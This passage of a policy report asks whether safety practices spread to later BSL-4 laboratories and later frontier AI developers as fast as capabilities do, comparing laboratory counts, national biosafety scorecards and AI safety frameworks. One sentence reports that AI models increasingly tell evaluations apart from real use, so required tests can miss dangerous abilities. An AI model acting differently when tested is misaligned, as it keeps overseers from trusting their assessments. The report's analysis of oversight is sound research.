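# Do safety practices spread as fast as frontier AI capabilities? Evidence from maximum-containment laboratories and later AI developers

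## What would it mean for safety practices to keep pace?

Scientists study the viruses behind Ebola and Lassa fever in maximum-containment laboratories, also called biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories. These handle pathogens that cause severe disease, spread readily and usually have no vaccine or treatment. A few countries had them first and others built their own later, with 51 in operation by early 2023 according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. Similarly, when one company trains an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model that can do something new, other companies soon have models that can do it too.

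Some of these capabilities could do great harm through accident or misuse, and the pioneers have often worked out precautions by the time others acquire the same capabilities. Do the later laboratories and AI companies also adopt those precautions, and if so, how much later?

A more familiar complaint is that rules trail science. *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists the speed of scientific advance, often too fast for regulators, among the main difficulties in overseeing risky biological research. That problem affects everyone, including pioneers. The question about followers is narrower and in one respect more hopeful, because someone has usually already written down precautions that a newcomer could copy.

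### The four biosafety levels

In the United States, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, defines the biosafety levels. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. Many other countries use a similar scale. The table follows the summary in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

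| Level | What the laboratory handles | One precaution |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Staff wear coats, gloves and eye protection at an ordinary bench |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if someone swallows or inhales them or gets them on the skin | Staff do anything that might splash or create an aerosol inside a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects the worker |
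| BSL-3 | Agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | Staff do all work inside a cabinet |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread that may cause life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment available | The laboratory is airtight and filters its exhaust air |

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) describes two kinds of BSL-4 laboratory. In a cabinet laboratory, staff touch the pathogen only through heavy rubber gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed cabinet. In a suit laboratory, they wear full-body suits with their own air supply and go through a chemical shower on the way out. In both, exhaust air passes through two fine filters in a row in case one fails, and nobody may work alone.

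A country that pays for a maximum-containment laboratory gets the filters and airlocks with the building. The manual also calls for long training before anyone starts work, close supervision of new staff and a strict inventory of stored samples. A construction firm cannot supply these practices. One reason to study laboratories is that a follower may acquire the safety equipment without adopting the practices.

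The current edition of WHO's manual has dropped the numbered levels and uses the term "maximum containment measures", though "BSL-4" remains the common name. WHO made the change because readers had come to assume that a pathogen's risk group determined which level of laboratory it needed, when the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. There is no single international definition of a maximum-containment laboratory, so King's College London counts those that meet WHO's criteria.

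### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research

Containment deals mainly with accidents. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) places it within biorisk management, which combines biosafety, biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research.

Biosafety covers measures against accidental infection or release, as when a technician pricks a finger with a contaminated needle. Biosecurity covers measures against theft, loss or deliberate misuse, as when a visitor leaves with a vial of virus. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or methods could also be used to cause harm. Even if nobody is infected and every vial is accounted for, the published method may help someone who wants to do harm. Oversight of such research means that someone weighs this possibility, ideally before the work begins. A country can have strict biosafety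 and biosecurity rules but no procedure for this oversight, so a single verdict on its "biosafety" may be misleading.

### The vocabulary of AI safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models are those that can do many kinds of tasks. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may be ordinary next year, even though its capabilities haven't changed. A later developer is a company or institute that reaches a given capability after the first developer did.

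Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for graded rules on releasing models, explains that the weights hold what the model has learned, and that publishing them lets other people reuse and alter it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and let customers send requests to a service.

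A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some safeguards into the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, and others into the service around it, such as a filter that screens questions and answers. If a developer publishes the model's weights, someone who downloads them runs the model without the filter and can try to train the refusals away. So if a later developer copies a pioneer's filters and then publishes its weights, the filters protect little beyond its own service.

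A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for how it will test models for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, describes the usual building block as an "if-then commitment". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) catalogues other parts that most frameworks share, including protection of model weights against theft, a schedule for testing, and conditions under which the company would halt a model's release or even its development.

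A framework is a document, whereas a safeguard is something that runs. A company can have either one without the other.

### Capability lag and safety lag

Capability lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a later developer reaching it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of two countries competing in AI, calls nearly the same quantity "calendar lag", the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The paper distinguishes this from catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The two can differ because a follower that is six months behind may reach the leader's current level in less than six months if it progresses faster than the leader did.

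Cost explains part of the lag. Training a model to a given standard costs less as methods and chips improve, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of this. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" is that the same spending buys a better model. The largest investor therefore reaches a new capability first, and by the time the cost has fallen enough for others to reach it, the largest investor has moved on to another.

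A follower can also catch up by learning from the leader's work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, this learning closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap between the two frontiers each month, on top of the progress the follower makes alone. With a δ of 10 per cent (a figure chosen only for illustration) and a gap of 50 points, learning adds 5 points in the first month, and less in later months if the gap narrows. Neither cheaper training nor knowledge gained from the leader gives the follower a testing programme. The model treats the follower's AI as a separate source of catastrophic risk on the assumption that nothing paces the follower's safety practices. Whether real followers behave this way has to be tested against evidence.

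A developer's safety lag is the time from when it reaches a capability to when it adopts the safety practice needed for that capability. The starting point does not depend on what the pioneer was doing at the time.

In an example with invented numbers, a pioneer's model becomes able in month 0 to guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A later developer's model can do the same in month 4, so the capability lag is 4 months. The later developer introduces the necessary tests and filters in month 18. Its safety lag is 18 − 4 = 14 months, during which it runs the model without those safeguards.

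If the capability had taken 12 months to arrive and the practice had still come in month 18, the safety lag would have been only 6 months. So when a capability spreads faster, the unprotected period gets longer even if nobody's safety work has slowed down. In the original example, adopting the practice in month 3 would have made the lag −1 month, and the precaution would have been in place before it was needed.

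Under a strict standard, safety practices keep pace when the safety lag is zero or less. It may be more realistic to require only that the lag not grow as more developers arrive and as they arrive sooner. Pioneers have safety lags too, and these can delay safety practices at all later developers. If the pioneer in the example had needed until month 5 to finish its own tests and filters, the later developer would have had nothing complete to copy in month 4.

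The same calculation works for a laboratory, but in years instead of months. The capability dates from when the laboratory opens, and the practice from when the country has, for example, a law requiring laboratories to report accidents.

### Rules, practice and results

The example gave the practice a single date, month 18, but "adopting a practice" can mean that a rule exists on paper, that people follow it, or that it prevents harm, and these may happen at different times. Suppose the later developer published its rule in month 10, began to follow it in month 18 and had filters that reliably stopped misuse only in month 26. Its safety lag is then 6, 14 or 22 months, depending on the meaning chosen. Two people who agree on all these dates could therefore disagree about whether safety had kept pace.

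Laboratories provide clear examples of people not following safety rules. The causes of staff exposure to pathogens listed in WHO's manual include ignored risk assessments and protective equipment that staff wore badly or not at all. AI provides a good example of how following a rule can fail to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A developer could therefore run every test its framework requires, on schedule, and still miss a dangerous ability.

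Most of the available data cover only written rules, largely because those are what outsiders can get. GAO compared the public laws, policies and guidelines of ten members of the G20 group of large economies with ten components of US biosafety and biosecurity. It did not assess whether any member implemented or enforced its rules. King's College London scores countries that have or plan BSL-4 laboratories on 41 measures, but warns against reading the scores as a sign of how rigorously a country applies its laws or how well its laboratories comply. It also gives separate indicators of national governance and stability as a rough guide to whether a government can carry out its own rules.

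The two comparisons count different things as rules. GAO includes guidelines, while King's College London gives points only for statutory measures. The CDC manual that sets out the four biosafety levels is advisory, though its editors recognise that some people use it as regulation. Under the King's College London scoring, the manual would earn no points by itself, however faithfully laboratories followed it. (Work in the United States on the most dangerous listed pathogens is also subject to binding regulations, with inspections and legal penalties.) Scores based on written rules can therefore be too high for a country that ignores good laws and too low for one whose laboratories are more careful than the law requires.

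AI developers' written safety commitments are newer and sometimes harder to check. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there were still few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their safety frameworks. Most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standard external audit existed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to determine whether the company had kept them. Even someone with full access to a company might not be able to tell whether it had kept a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

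Results are harder still to measure, because the worst outcomes are rare. A laboratory with a 1 per cent chance of a serious escape each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with about 99 per cent for a laboratory with a 0.1 per cent annual chance. Ten years without an escape is therefore weak evidence of which laboratory is safer, even though one is ten times as likely to have an escape in any given year. So where records exist, smaller accidents, inspections and deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard are more informative than the absence of catastrophe.

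The laboratory record comes first because it is much longer than the AI record. It shows when laboratories opened, which rules governments passed and what changed after accidents. From this we can infer what brought latecomers up to standard in the places where they reached it. Those patterns support predictions about AI developers that could turn out false. We then test the predictions against evidence on how soon later developers reach frontier capabilities, followed by what they publish, what they do and whether it works. Maximum-containment laboratories are few because they cost so much to build and run, as WHO's manual notes, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy an open-weight model. Predictions that depend on slow construction may therefore not hold for AI.

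## How fast did maximum-containment laboratories spread?

Before 1990 the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories, one at the army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and one at the CDC in Atlanta. Georgia State University, the National Institutes of Health and a private research foundation in San Antonio had each added one by 2000. *Oversight Without Obstruction* (Manuel, 2008) takes these figures from a 2007 GAO report, which counted ten more laboratories since the attacks of September 2001.

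That makes fifteen, three times as many as in 2000, but the ten include laboratories that were still under construction or only planned. Other American counts from those years look contradictory because they also include unfinished laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 11 laboratories in 2007, with four under construction, and another of 12 in 2008, with three under construction and two unconfirmed. Without the unfinished and unconfirmed laboratories, both counts come to seven. GAO's own figure for 2008 was five, the same as in 2000. So seven years into the boom, the country had gained at most two working laboratories.

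### Growth worldwide

The best-known global counts of maximum-containment laboratories come from Global BioLabs, a mapping project run by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University in Virginia. *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens*, by the project's founders, Lentzos and Koblentz (2021), counted 59 laboratories in 23 countries. The total had reached 67 by September 2022, according to George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022), and 69 in 27 countries by early 2023. All three totals include laboratories that were planned or under construction. Of the 69 laboratories, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned.

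The usual figure for the early 2010s is about 25 working laboratories. It follows from Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023), which cites a report in *Science* that the 51 working laboratories were roughly double the number a decade earlier. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 per cent a year, since (51 ÷ 25)^(1/10) ≈ 1.07. Other pairs of counts give quite different rates.

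| Earlier count | Later count | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 working, early 2010s | 51 working, early 2023 | 7% |
| About 25 working, early 2010s | 69 working, unfinished or planned, early 2023 | 11% |
| 59 working, unfinished or planned, mid-2021 | 69 on the same basis, early 2023 | 10% |
| 38 of unstated status, 2010–11 | 51 working, early 2023 | 2.5% |

The second row shows an easy mistake, which is to compare working laboratories with a total that includes 18 planned ones that had not opened. The third row uses the same kind of count at both dates, but it covers only about 20 months, and some of the increase may come from better searching.

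The last row uses an alternative starting figure of 38 laboratories worldwide, ten of them in the United States, from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. This is probably too high for laboratories that were already operating. At least 20 of the roughly 60 on the 2021 map dated from the previous decade, according to George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* (2021). If 51 were operating in early 2023 and at least 20 of those were recent, no more than about 31 could have been open in 2011, unless several have since closed. A 2012 list in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* names 17 sites outside the United States. Adding seven to ten American laboratories gives a total of 24 to 27, which also suggests that 38 is too high.

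A starting figure of 25 to 31 working laboratories implies growth of 4 to 7 per cent a year, or about two, perhaps three, new ones annually. The number of host countries matters more for national rules, and it grew more slowly. The 2012 list covers 12 countries, including the United States, but leaves out Switzerland, which had an approved laboratory by January 2013. In February 2026 GAO counted working laboratories in 19 countries plus Taiwan, an increase of roughly one host every two years.

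### Why the counts disagree

Garbuglia and colleagues list three worldwide totals for BSL-4 laboratories, the highest more than two and a half times the lowest. WHO reported 43, Global BioLabs reported 69, and a 2025 survey by Muluneh and colleagues in the *Journal of Public Health* reported 110, in 34 countries.

Part of the difference between the counts comes from mixing stages of construction, as in the American counts. If WHO's 43 covers only working laboratories, it should be compared with the 51, and a few years' difference in date could explain the remaining gap. This is a guess, because the review gives no date for WHO's figure. The review also describes the 69 as operational or under construction, although 15 of them were only planned. Medical Brief mistakenly places the 51 working laboratories in 27 countries, a number that includes countries with no working laboratory yet.

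The count also depends on whether one counts institutions or the sealed suites within them. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* lists eight nationally approved facilities in the European Union as of January 2013, with at least 20 separate subunits between them. Definitions also vary, as the European list goes by national approval, whereas Global BioLabs applies WHO's criteria.

Either difference might account for much of the 110. Muluneh and colleagues place 46 per cent of their laboratories, about 51, in WHO's European Region, whereas Global BioLabs found 26 in Europe. The region extends into Central Asia, but Kazakhstan is the only host there on the Global BioLabs list. Europe therefore accounts for about 25 of the 41-laboratory gap between the two totals. Researchers at King's College London seem unlikely to have overlooked half the laboratories on their own continent, so it is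 more plausible that Muluneh and colleagues used a broader definition or counted smaller units.

GAO's figure is the most recent, but it comes from the Global BioLabs map, so it isn't an independent check. Adding the four countries planning or building laboratories brings the total to 24 hosts, three fewer than in 2023. GAO does not explain the drop, which could reflect abandoned plans or a revised map. Kyrgyzstan's status is also unclear. Garbuglia and colleagues write that it established a BSL-4 laboratory with Canadian support, but it was not among the 27 hosts in 2023.

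### Counting without a register

No official body keeps a complete international register that could settle these disagreements. Nobody had published a central list until Global BioLabs released its map in 2021, according to Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity*. The Global BioLabs researchers started from earlier studies, searched institutions' websites and the scientific literature, wrote to the laboratories and asked outside experts to check the result. They could have missed a laboratory that publishes little and did not reply.

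Governments hold some of the missing information. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, are supposed to declare their BSL-4 laboratories each year. King's College London found that only nine of the 27 countries with these laboratories made their declarations public, while 16 filed them privately and two filed nothing.

Records of BSL-3 laboratories, one level below maximum containment, are much worse. According to the 2007 GAO report, 1,356 American BSL-3 laboratories had registered to handle pathogens on the federal list of dangerous agents. Laboratories that handled none of the listed agents did not have to register, so nobody knew how many there were, and no single agency was responsible for tracking all BSL-3 laboratories. Peters (2018) tried to build a world database and found that the available information covered BSL-4 laboratories but not the spread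 of BSL-3 ones. Muluneh and colleagues have since counted 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States.

In an earlier attempt, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, searched scientific publications for BSL-3 laboratories and found them in 57 countries. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* acknowledges that this method misses many laboratories that diagnose disease but rarely publish. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases and high containment laboratory* treats the 57 as a number of laboratories and calls it suspiciously close to the 55 active "BSL-3+" laboratories (BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions) on the Global BioLabs list. However, *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* describes CSET's 57 as countries.

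The same risk study estimates each country's potential for a laboratory leak partly from the floor area of its laboratories, and uses an average where the area is unknown. King's College London had areas for only 46 of the 69 BSL-4 laboratories it listed, so a third of them would need that average. The King's graph of growth since 1970 also omits working laboratories whose first year it could not establish, and without that year nobody can calculate a laboratory's safety lag. Accident rates are uncertain too, because the same number of accidents gives a rate per laboratory more than twice as high if there are 51 laboratories instead of 110.

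### What set off the building booms

King's College London traces the growth to the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed several people in the United States and raised fears of deliberate attack, and to the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Asia, which raised fears of natural epidemics.

In the United States, worries about farming added to the demand. Foot-and-mouth disease had devastated British livestock in 2001, and Congress heard testimony in 2003 that more than 40 foreign animal diseases threatened American agriculture. In 2004, President George W. Bush ordered the development of secure laboratories for such diseases. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, meanwhile, declared a serious shortage of BSL-3 and BSL-4 space and paid for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities.

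COVID-19 set off another round of expansion. Between the start of the pandemic and early 2023, nine countries announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories, and five of those countries had never had one. Some countries have also built BSL-3 laboratories quickly. *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network* describes a rapid expansion in India, where separate government departments built laboratories for their own needs and staff capabilities varied. Twenty-two of these laboratories now belong to a national network.

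New laboratories are announced soon after a crisis but take much longer to open. Most of the 51 laboratories operating in early 2023 were therefore responses to earlier crises, and COVID-19 had barely begun to affect the number in operation.

### Who owns them and where they are going

Governments own most maximum-containment laboratories, so in many countries the state that writes the safety rules also runs the laboratory. Of the 66 whose owner King's College London could identify, 41 were government public-health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, ten belonged to universities and two were private. Nearly half of the laboratories whose size is known occupy less than 200 square metres, about the area of a singles tennis court. Roughly three-quarters are, or will be, in urban areas.

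The next laboratories will have a different geography from the existing ones, as the regional figures for early 2023 show.

| Region | Operating | Under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 2 |
| North America | 12 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 11 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 |
| South America | 0 | 1 |

Europe and North America had 71 per cent of the working laboratories but only 28 per cent of the forthcoming ones. Asia had 18 per cent of the working laboratories and 61 per cent of the forthcoming ones. India alone had announced four, in addition to the two it already had. Some of Asia's forthcoming laboratories are in Southeast Asia. *fastFacts Biosecurity 2024* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that oversight there may not be sufficient for the laboratories that governments have said they want.

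### From decision to operation

Even an experienced country can take two decades to set up one laboratory. The 2004 American order led to the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, meant to replace an ageing animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. In 2008 officials expected to start construction in early 2010 and finish in about four years. In December 2022, *The future home of the world's most dangerous pathogens* (Scoles, 2022) reported on the worries of residents near the new site in Manhattan, Kansas. According to *Build-out continues on state-of-the-art animal disease lab* (Thierry, 2026), the government was still moving the work from Plum Island in August 2026, 22 years after the order and 12 years after construction was originally expected to finish.

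Mainland China built its first BSL-4 laboratory faster. The Chinese Academy of Sciences approved the laboratory, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in 2003, the year of the SARS outbreak. According to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*, the building was completed in 2014 with French help and cost 300 million yuan (about US$44 million). *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a paper by staff at the institute, explains that China began its training programme for users after establishing the laboratory. The building therefore took 11 years from approval to completion, and training its users took additional time.

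Brazil is now going through the same process with Orion, the only South American laboratory among the plans on the 2023 list. Estadão's *Projeto Orion* describes it as still under construction in Campinas, in the state of São Paulo. It will be the first maximum-containment laboratory in Latin America and the only one in the world connected to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for studying the structure of materials. The institute building it already trains people for BSL-3 work in mock rooms that reproduce both BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories (Correa, 2026, *CNPEM abre inscrições para nova turma de treinamento em laboratórios NB-3*). Brazil has thus begun building related skills before its laboratory opens, whereas China started its user programme after its laboratory had opened.

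These cases suggest that a new host has around a decade between approving a laboratory and using it. King's College London pointed out in 2023 that countries with weak rules and unfinished laboratories still had time to improve their laws. There can also be a further check before research begins. In September 2026, the University of Saskatchewan was preparing Canada's first non-government BSL-4 laboratory. BSL-4 research may not begin there until the facility meets federal safety and security requirements, according to *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026), from VIDO, the university's vaccine and infectious-disease organisation.

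## Did national biosafety rules keep pace with the laboratories?

By early 2023, most countries with a maximum-containment laboratory, or plans for one, had laws to prevent laboratory accidents. Fewer than half had strong laws against the theft or misuse of pathogens, and only Canada had a law on dual-use research. These findings are from scorecards that King's College London published with its laboratory counts.

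The scores cover each country's law at a single date, so they can't show whether rules improved as more laboratories opened. King's College London nevertheless concluded that oversight had not yet improved with the boom in laboratory construction since COVID-19. The scores are better evidence of which countries had rules before their first laboratory opened and which still lacked them when laboratories were already running.

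### How the scorecards work

The scorecards cover the 27 hosts, including Taiwan, and use 41 metrics worth 48 points. Biosafety accounts for 20 points, biosecurity for 18 and dual-use research for 10. For most metrics, a country gets one point if it has a relevant national rule. The biosafety metrics include separate ones for staff training, protective equipment and accident reporting. A law on dual-use research earns four points, so a country without one cannot score more than six out of ten in that field.

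Eight of the points do not depend on binding rules. A country can get two for having a national association of biosafety professionals, five for taking part in treaties and international groups, and one if its scientists have adopted their own standards for dual-use research.

Some laws count more than once, with whistleblower protection earning a point in each of the three fields and an official list of dangerous pathogens earning a point in two. India scored 11 out of 48, and six of those points came from whistleblower protection, a pathogen list and export controls. The other five came from its biosafety association and its international commitments. India scored zero on the 12 metrics for what laboratories must do to prevent accidents, such as training and decontamination.

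### Biosafety first, dual-use research last

Host countries scored much higher on biosafety than on biosecurity, and lowest on dual-use research. The last column shows the average of the 27 countries' scores.

| Field | Countries scoring high | Average share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 21 of 27 | 73% |
| Biosecurity | 12 of 27 | 59% |
| Dual-use research | 1 of 27 | 17% |

Dual-use research would rank last even if legislation were not given extra weight. In 22 of the 27 countries, no national body or research funder was responsible for reviewing it. Canada and Taiwan had a national body, while Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States relied on funding agencies.

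Experienced host countries can score well in one field and poorly in another. Germany scored 19 out of 20 on biosafety but 9 out of 18 on biosecurity. Switzerland scored 16 and 6, and South Africa scored 16 and 4. China did well on both, with 18 and 15, but got no points for dual-use research.

Biosecurity scores also make some countries look more secure than they are, because the most common measure, export controls, does little to protect a laboratory from its own staff. Twenty-four countries had these controls, which restrict sending pathogens or equipment abroad. Only 14 required checks that people with access to dangerous pathogens were trustworthy, and 11 had rules on information and computer security. Just two, France and the United States, earned the point for DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the requested sequence.

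The ranking of the three fields may reflect their age. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced its guidelines on genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). US health officials told GAO that "biosecurity" became the usual word for protecting pathogens against theft only in the late 1990s. The earliest US dual-use policy that GAO traces dates from 2012. If age is the explanation, precautions take decades to spread from the country that pioneers them to most other countries' laws, while a country can build its first maximum-containment laboratory in about one decade.

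### Are first-time hosts the problem?

Seven of the 27 hosts appear to have had no working laboratory in early 2023, judging from where King's College London found laboratories planned or under construction. The scores of these seven hosts fall into two groups.

| Host | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
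| Spain | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 | 30 |
| Brazil | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Philippines | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| *Median of the 20 established hosts* | *17.5* | *12* | *1.5* | *29.5* |

The gap between first-time and established hosts depends heavily on which average is used. The median total for first-time hosts is 28, only 1.5 points below that of established hosts. But the mean is about 20, almost ten points below, because three of the seven first-time hosts scored so poorly. None of the seven scored between 12 and 27, so neither average describes a typical first-time host.

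Singapore, Spain, Kazakhstan and Brazil had most of the biosafety rules on the scorecard before they had a working laboratory, so on paper their safety lag for biosafety was negative. The Philippines, Côte d'Ivoire and Saudi Arabia had few of these rules, but their lag had not begun because none had a working laboratory. Côte d'Ivoire had the least time left to add them, since its laboratory was already under construction. Neither Côte d'Ivoire's three biosafety points nor Saudi Arabia's one point came from a national biosafety rule.

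Gabon and India were in a worse position because they already had laboratories in operation and their totals were only 4 and 11. Their safety lag was growing every year. A policy aimed only at newcomers would miss two of the five countries with the weakest laws.

Being new may still matter. Three of the seven first-time hosts were in the bottom five, compared with two of the 20 established ones. But seven countries are too few to settle the question. If being new made no difference, at least three of the bottom five would be first-time hosts about 9 per cent of the time.

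The quality of a country's government may be a better guide to its biorisk management total than its experience. King's College London combined seven existing indexes of matters such as corruption, political freedom and conflict into scores for governance and stability. The average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the biorisk management total, so it accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation between countries (0.61² ≈ 0.37). The five countries with the lowest totals all scored below 50 on both governance and stability, on a scale that ranks host countries against each other from 0 to 100. Brazil, China, Kazakhstan and Russia also scored below 50 on both, but their biorisk management totals ranged from 27 to 33. Those four had passed a fair number of rules, so the doubt is more about whether their governments enforce them.

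Weak governance is a bigger concern for new laboratories than for existing ones. Ten of the 18 laboratories planned or under construction were in countries that scored below 50 on governance, compared with 12 of the 51 operating in early 2023.

Membership in international groups is a poor substitute for national law. India scored 10 out of 14 and Saudi Arabia scored 9 on a separate measure of engagement with treaties and international groups, both higher than China. Joining a group evidently takes less effort than passing a law and setting up an agency to enforce it.

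### How other countries compare with American guidance

GAO's 2026 comparison of ten G20 members covered ten components from the CDC and NIH biosafety manual: risk assessment, a biosafety programme, a biosecurity programme, occupational health, emergency response, institutional policies, review of research, training, inventory and transport. GAO searched each member's public documents for equivalent wording that applied to all biological agents, not just the most dangerous ones.

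The auditors divided most components into parts and rated each part. They called a component comparable if most of its parts had all or nearly all of the content in the American text, and somewhat comparable if the match was partial. The last two columns below show the earlier scores for binding law, where they exist.

| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable | Biosafety law, 2023 (of 20) | Biosecurity law, 2023 (of 18) |
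|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 15 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 | – | – |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 17 |

Biosecurity was again weaker than biosafety. Nine of the ten members had at least partly comparable text on risk assessment, biosafety programmes and training, but only Canada's text on biosecurity programmes was fully comparable, and three members had none. The documents from Australia, China and the European Union left out oversight of dual-use research, which the American manual includes in a biosecurity programme.

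American rules are stricter for high-risk agents, such as the Ebola virus, and for certain dual-use experiments. Anyone who wants access to these agents must first pass a government security check. The laboratory must submit a biosafety plan to federal officials, hold drills, inspect itself every year and admit federal inspectors who arrive unannounced. It must also immediately report any theft, loss, release or staff exposure.

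GAO identified these extra precautions for nine of the ten components, and few other members had equivalents. Canada matched seven, and Australia and China matched six each. Five more members had a mix of full and partial matches for most of the nine, and two had little or nothing comparable for most. But China's documents called for a security plan without security checks on individuals, and Canada's did not require an annual review of the biosafety plan or drills to test it.

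Some of these gaps may not be real, because GAO's auditors used only public documents. GAO points out that governments may keep rules on the most dangerous pathogens secret. Still, public documents contain the least about the kind of work that most needs a BSL-4 laboratory.

### Why India and Japan change places

Japan matched none of the ten American components despite being near the top on binding law, while India, near the bottom, matched all ten at least partly.

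India's rules are mostly advisory, and only GAO's comparison counts advisory documents. The auditors found that India's documents cover biosafety programmes, training, inventory and transport in enough detail. The two comparisons may also differ because India issued or revised documents between them. India never answered GAO's emails or diplomatic note, so the auditors relied on documents that they and the Law Library of Congress could find.

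The American manual is also advisory, so India's ten matches mean that its advice resembles American advice. The United States has stricter precautions for high-risk work, and most of them are binding. India's documents were only somewhat comparable to these precautions for five of the nine components.

Japan has binding rules, but they cover too few organisms for GAO's comparison. GAO found two Japanese documents with containment measures and biosafety levels, but excluded both because they applied only to genetically modified organisms. It considered Japan's guidelines for high-risk agents separately. Bacteria that are neither genetically modified nor high-risk may not be covered by any of these documents.

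Japan's gap is probably less serious than India's for maximum-containment laboratories, because a missing rule for ordinary bacteria hardly affects them, while a missing legal duty to train staff or report accidents affects them directly. Indian laboratories may follow the national advice closely, but the 2023 scores suggest that the government had little biosafety law to compel those that didn't.

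The United Kingdom is a milder example of the same disagreement. It scored 17 out of 18 for biosecurity law, yet the auditors found no comparable text on biosecurity programmes or inventories, probably because its binding rules, like Japan's, apply only to listed pathogens.

### What the rules reveal about practice

Neither comparison measured compliance, but both contain some indirect evidence about practice. Japanese officials told GAO that research institutes generally take the rules for genetically modified organisms into account in other work too. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology has published its own biosafety manual, which covers project approval and the transport of biological materials, and the University of Tokyo has issued a guideline with chapters on biosafety and waste. These documents show that institutions can fill gaps in national guidance, but neither the documents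 nor the officials' assurance shows what staff actually do.

Some BSL-3 laboratories have added precautions without national rules requiring them. The "BSL-3+" laboratories that King's College London listed use measures such as extra training, respirators or showers on the way out. There was no international guidance, and very little national guidance, on which precautions the label requires. Hardly any research had tested whether these measures make the laboratories' riskier experiments safe enough.

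Outsiders have few other ways to check. Fewer than half of the working BSL-4 laboratories linked to their scientific publications on their websites, so it can be hard to find out even what research a laboratory does. King's College London recommended that laboratories adopt ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks, partly because following it produces records that regulators and other outsiders can audit.

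### American dual-use policy since 2024

In a well-documented case in the United States, the responsible department did not apply an existing rule. A 2012 policy required agencies to review seven kinds of federally funded experiment if they involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy set out how universities and other institutions should identify such work. Guidance in 2017 added federal review of research expected to create, transfer or use pathogens with an enhanced potential to cause a pandemic.

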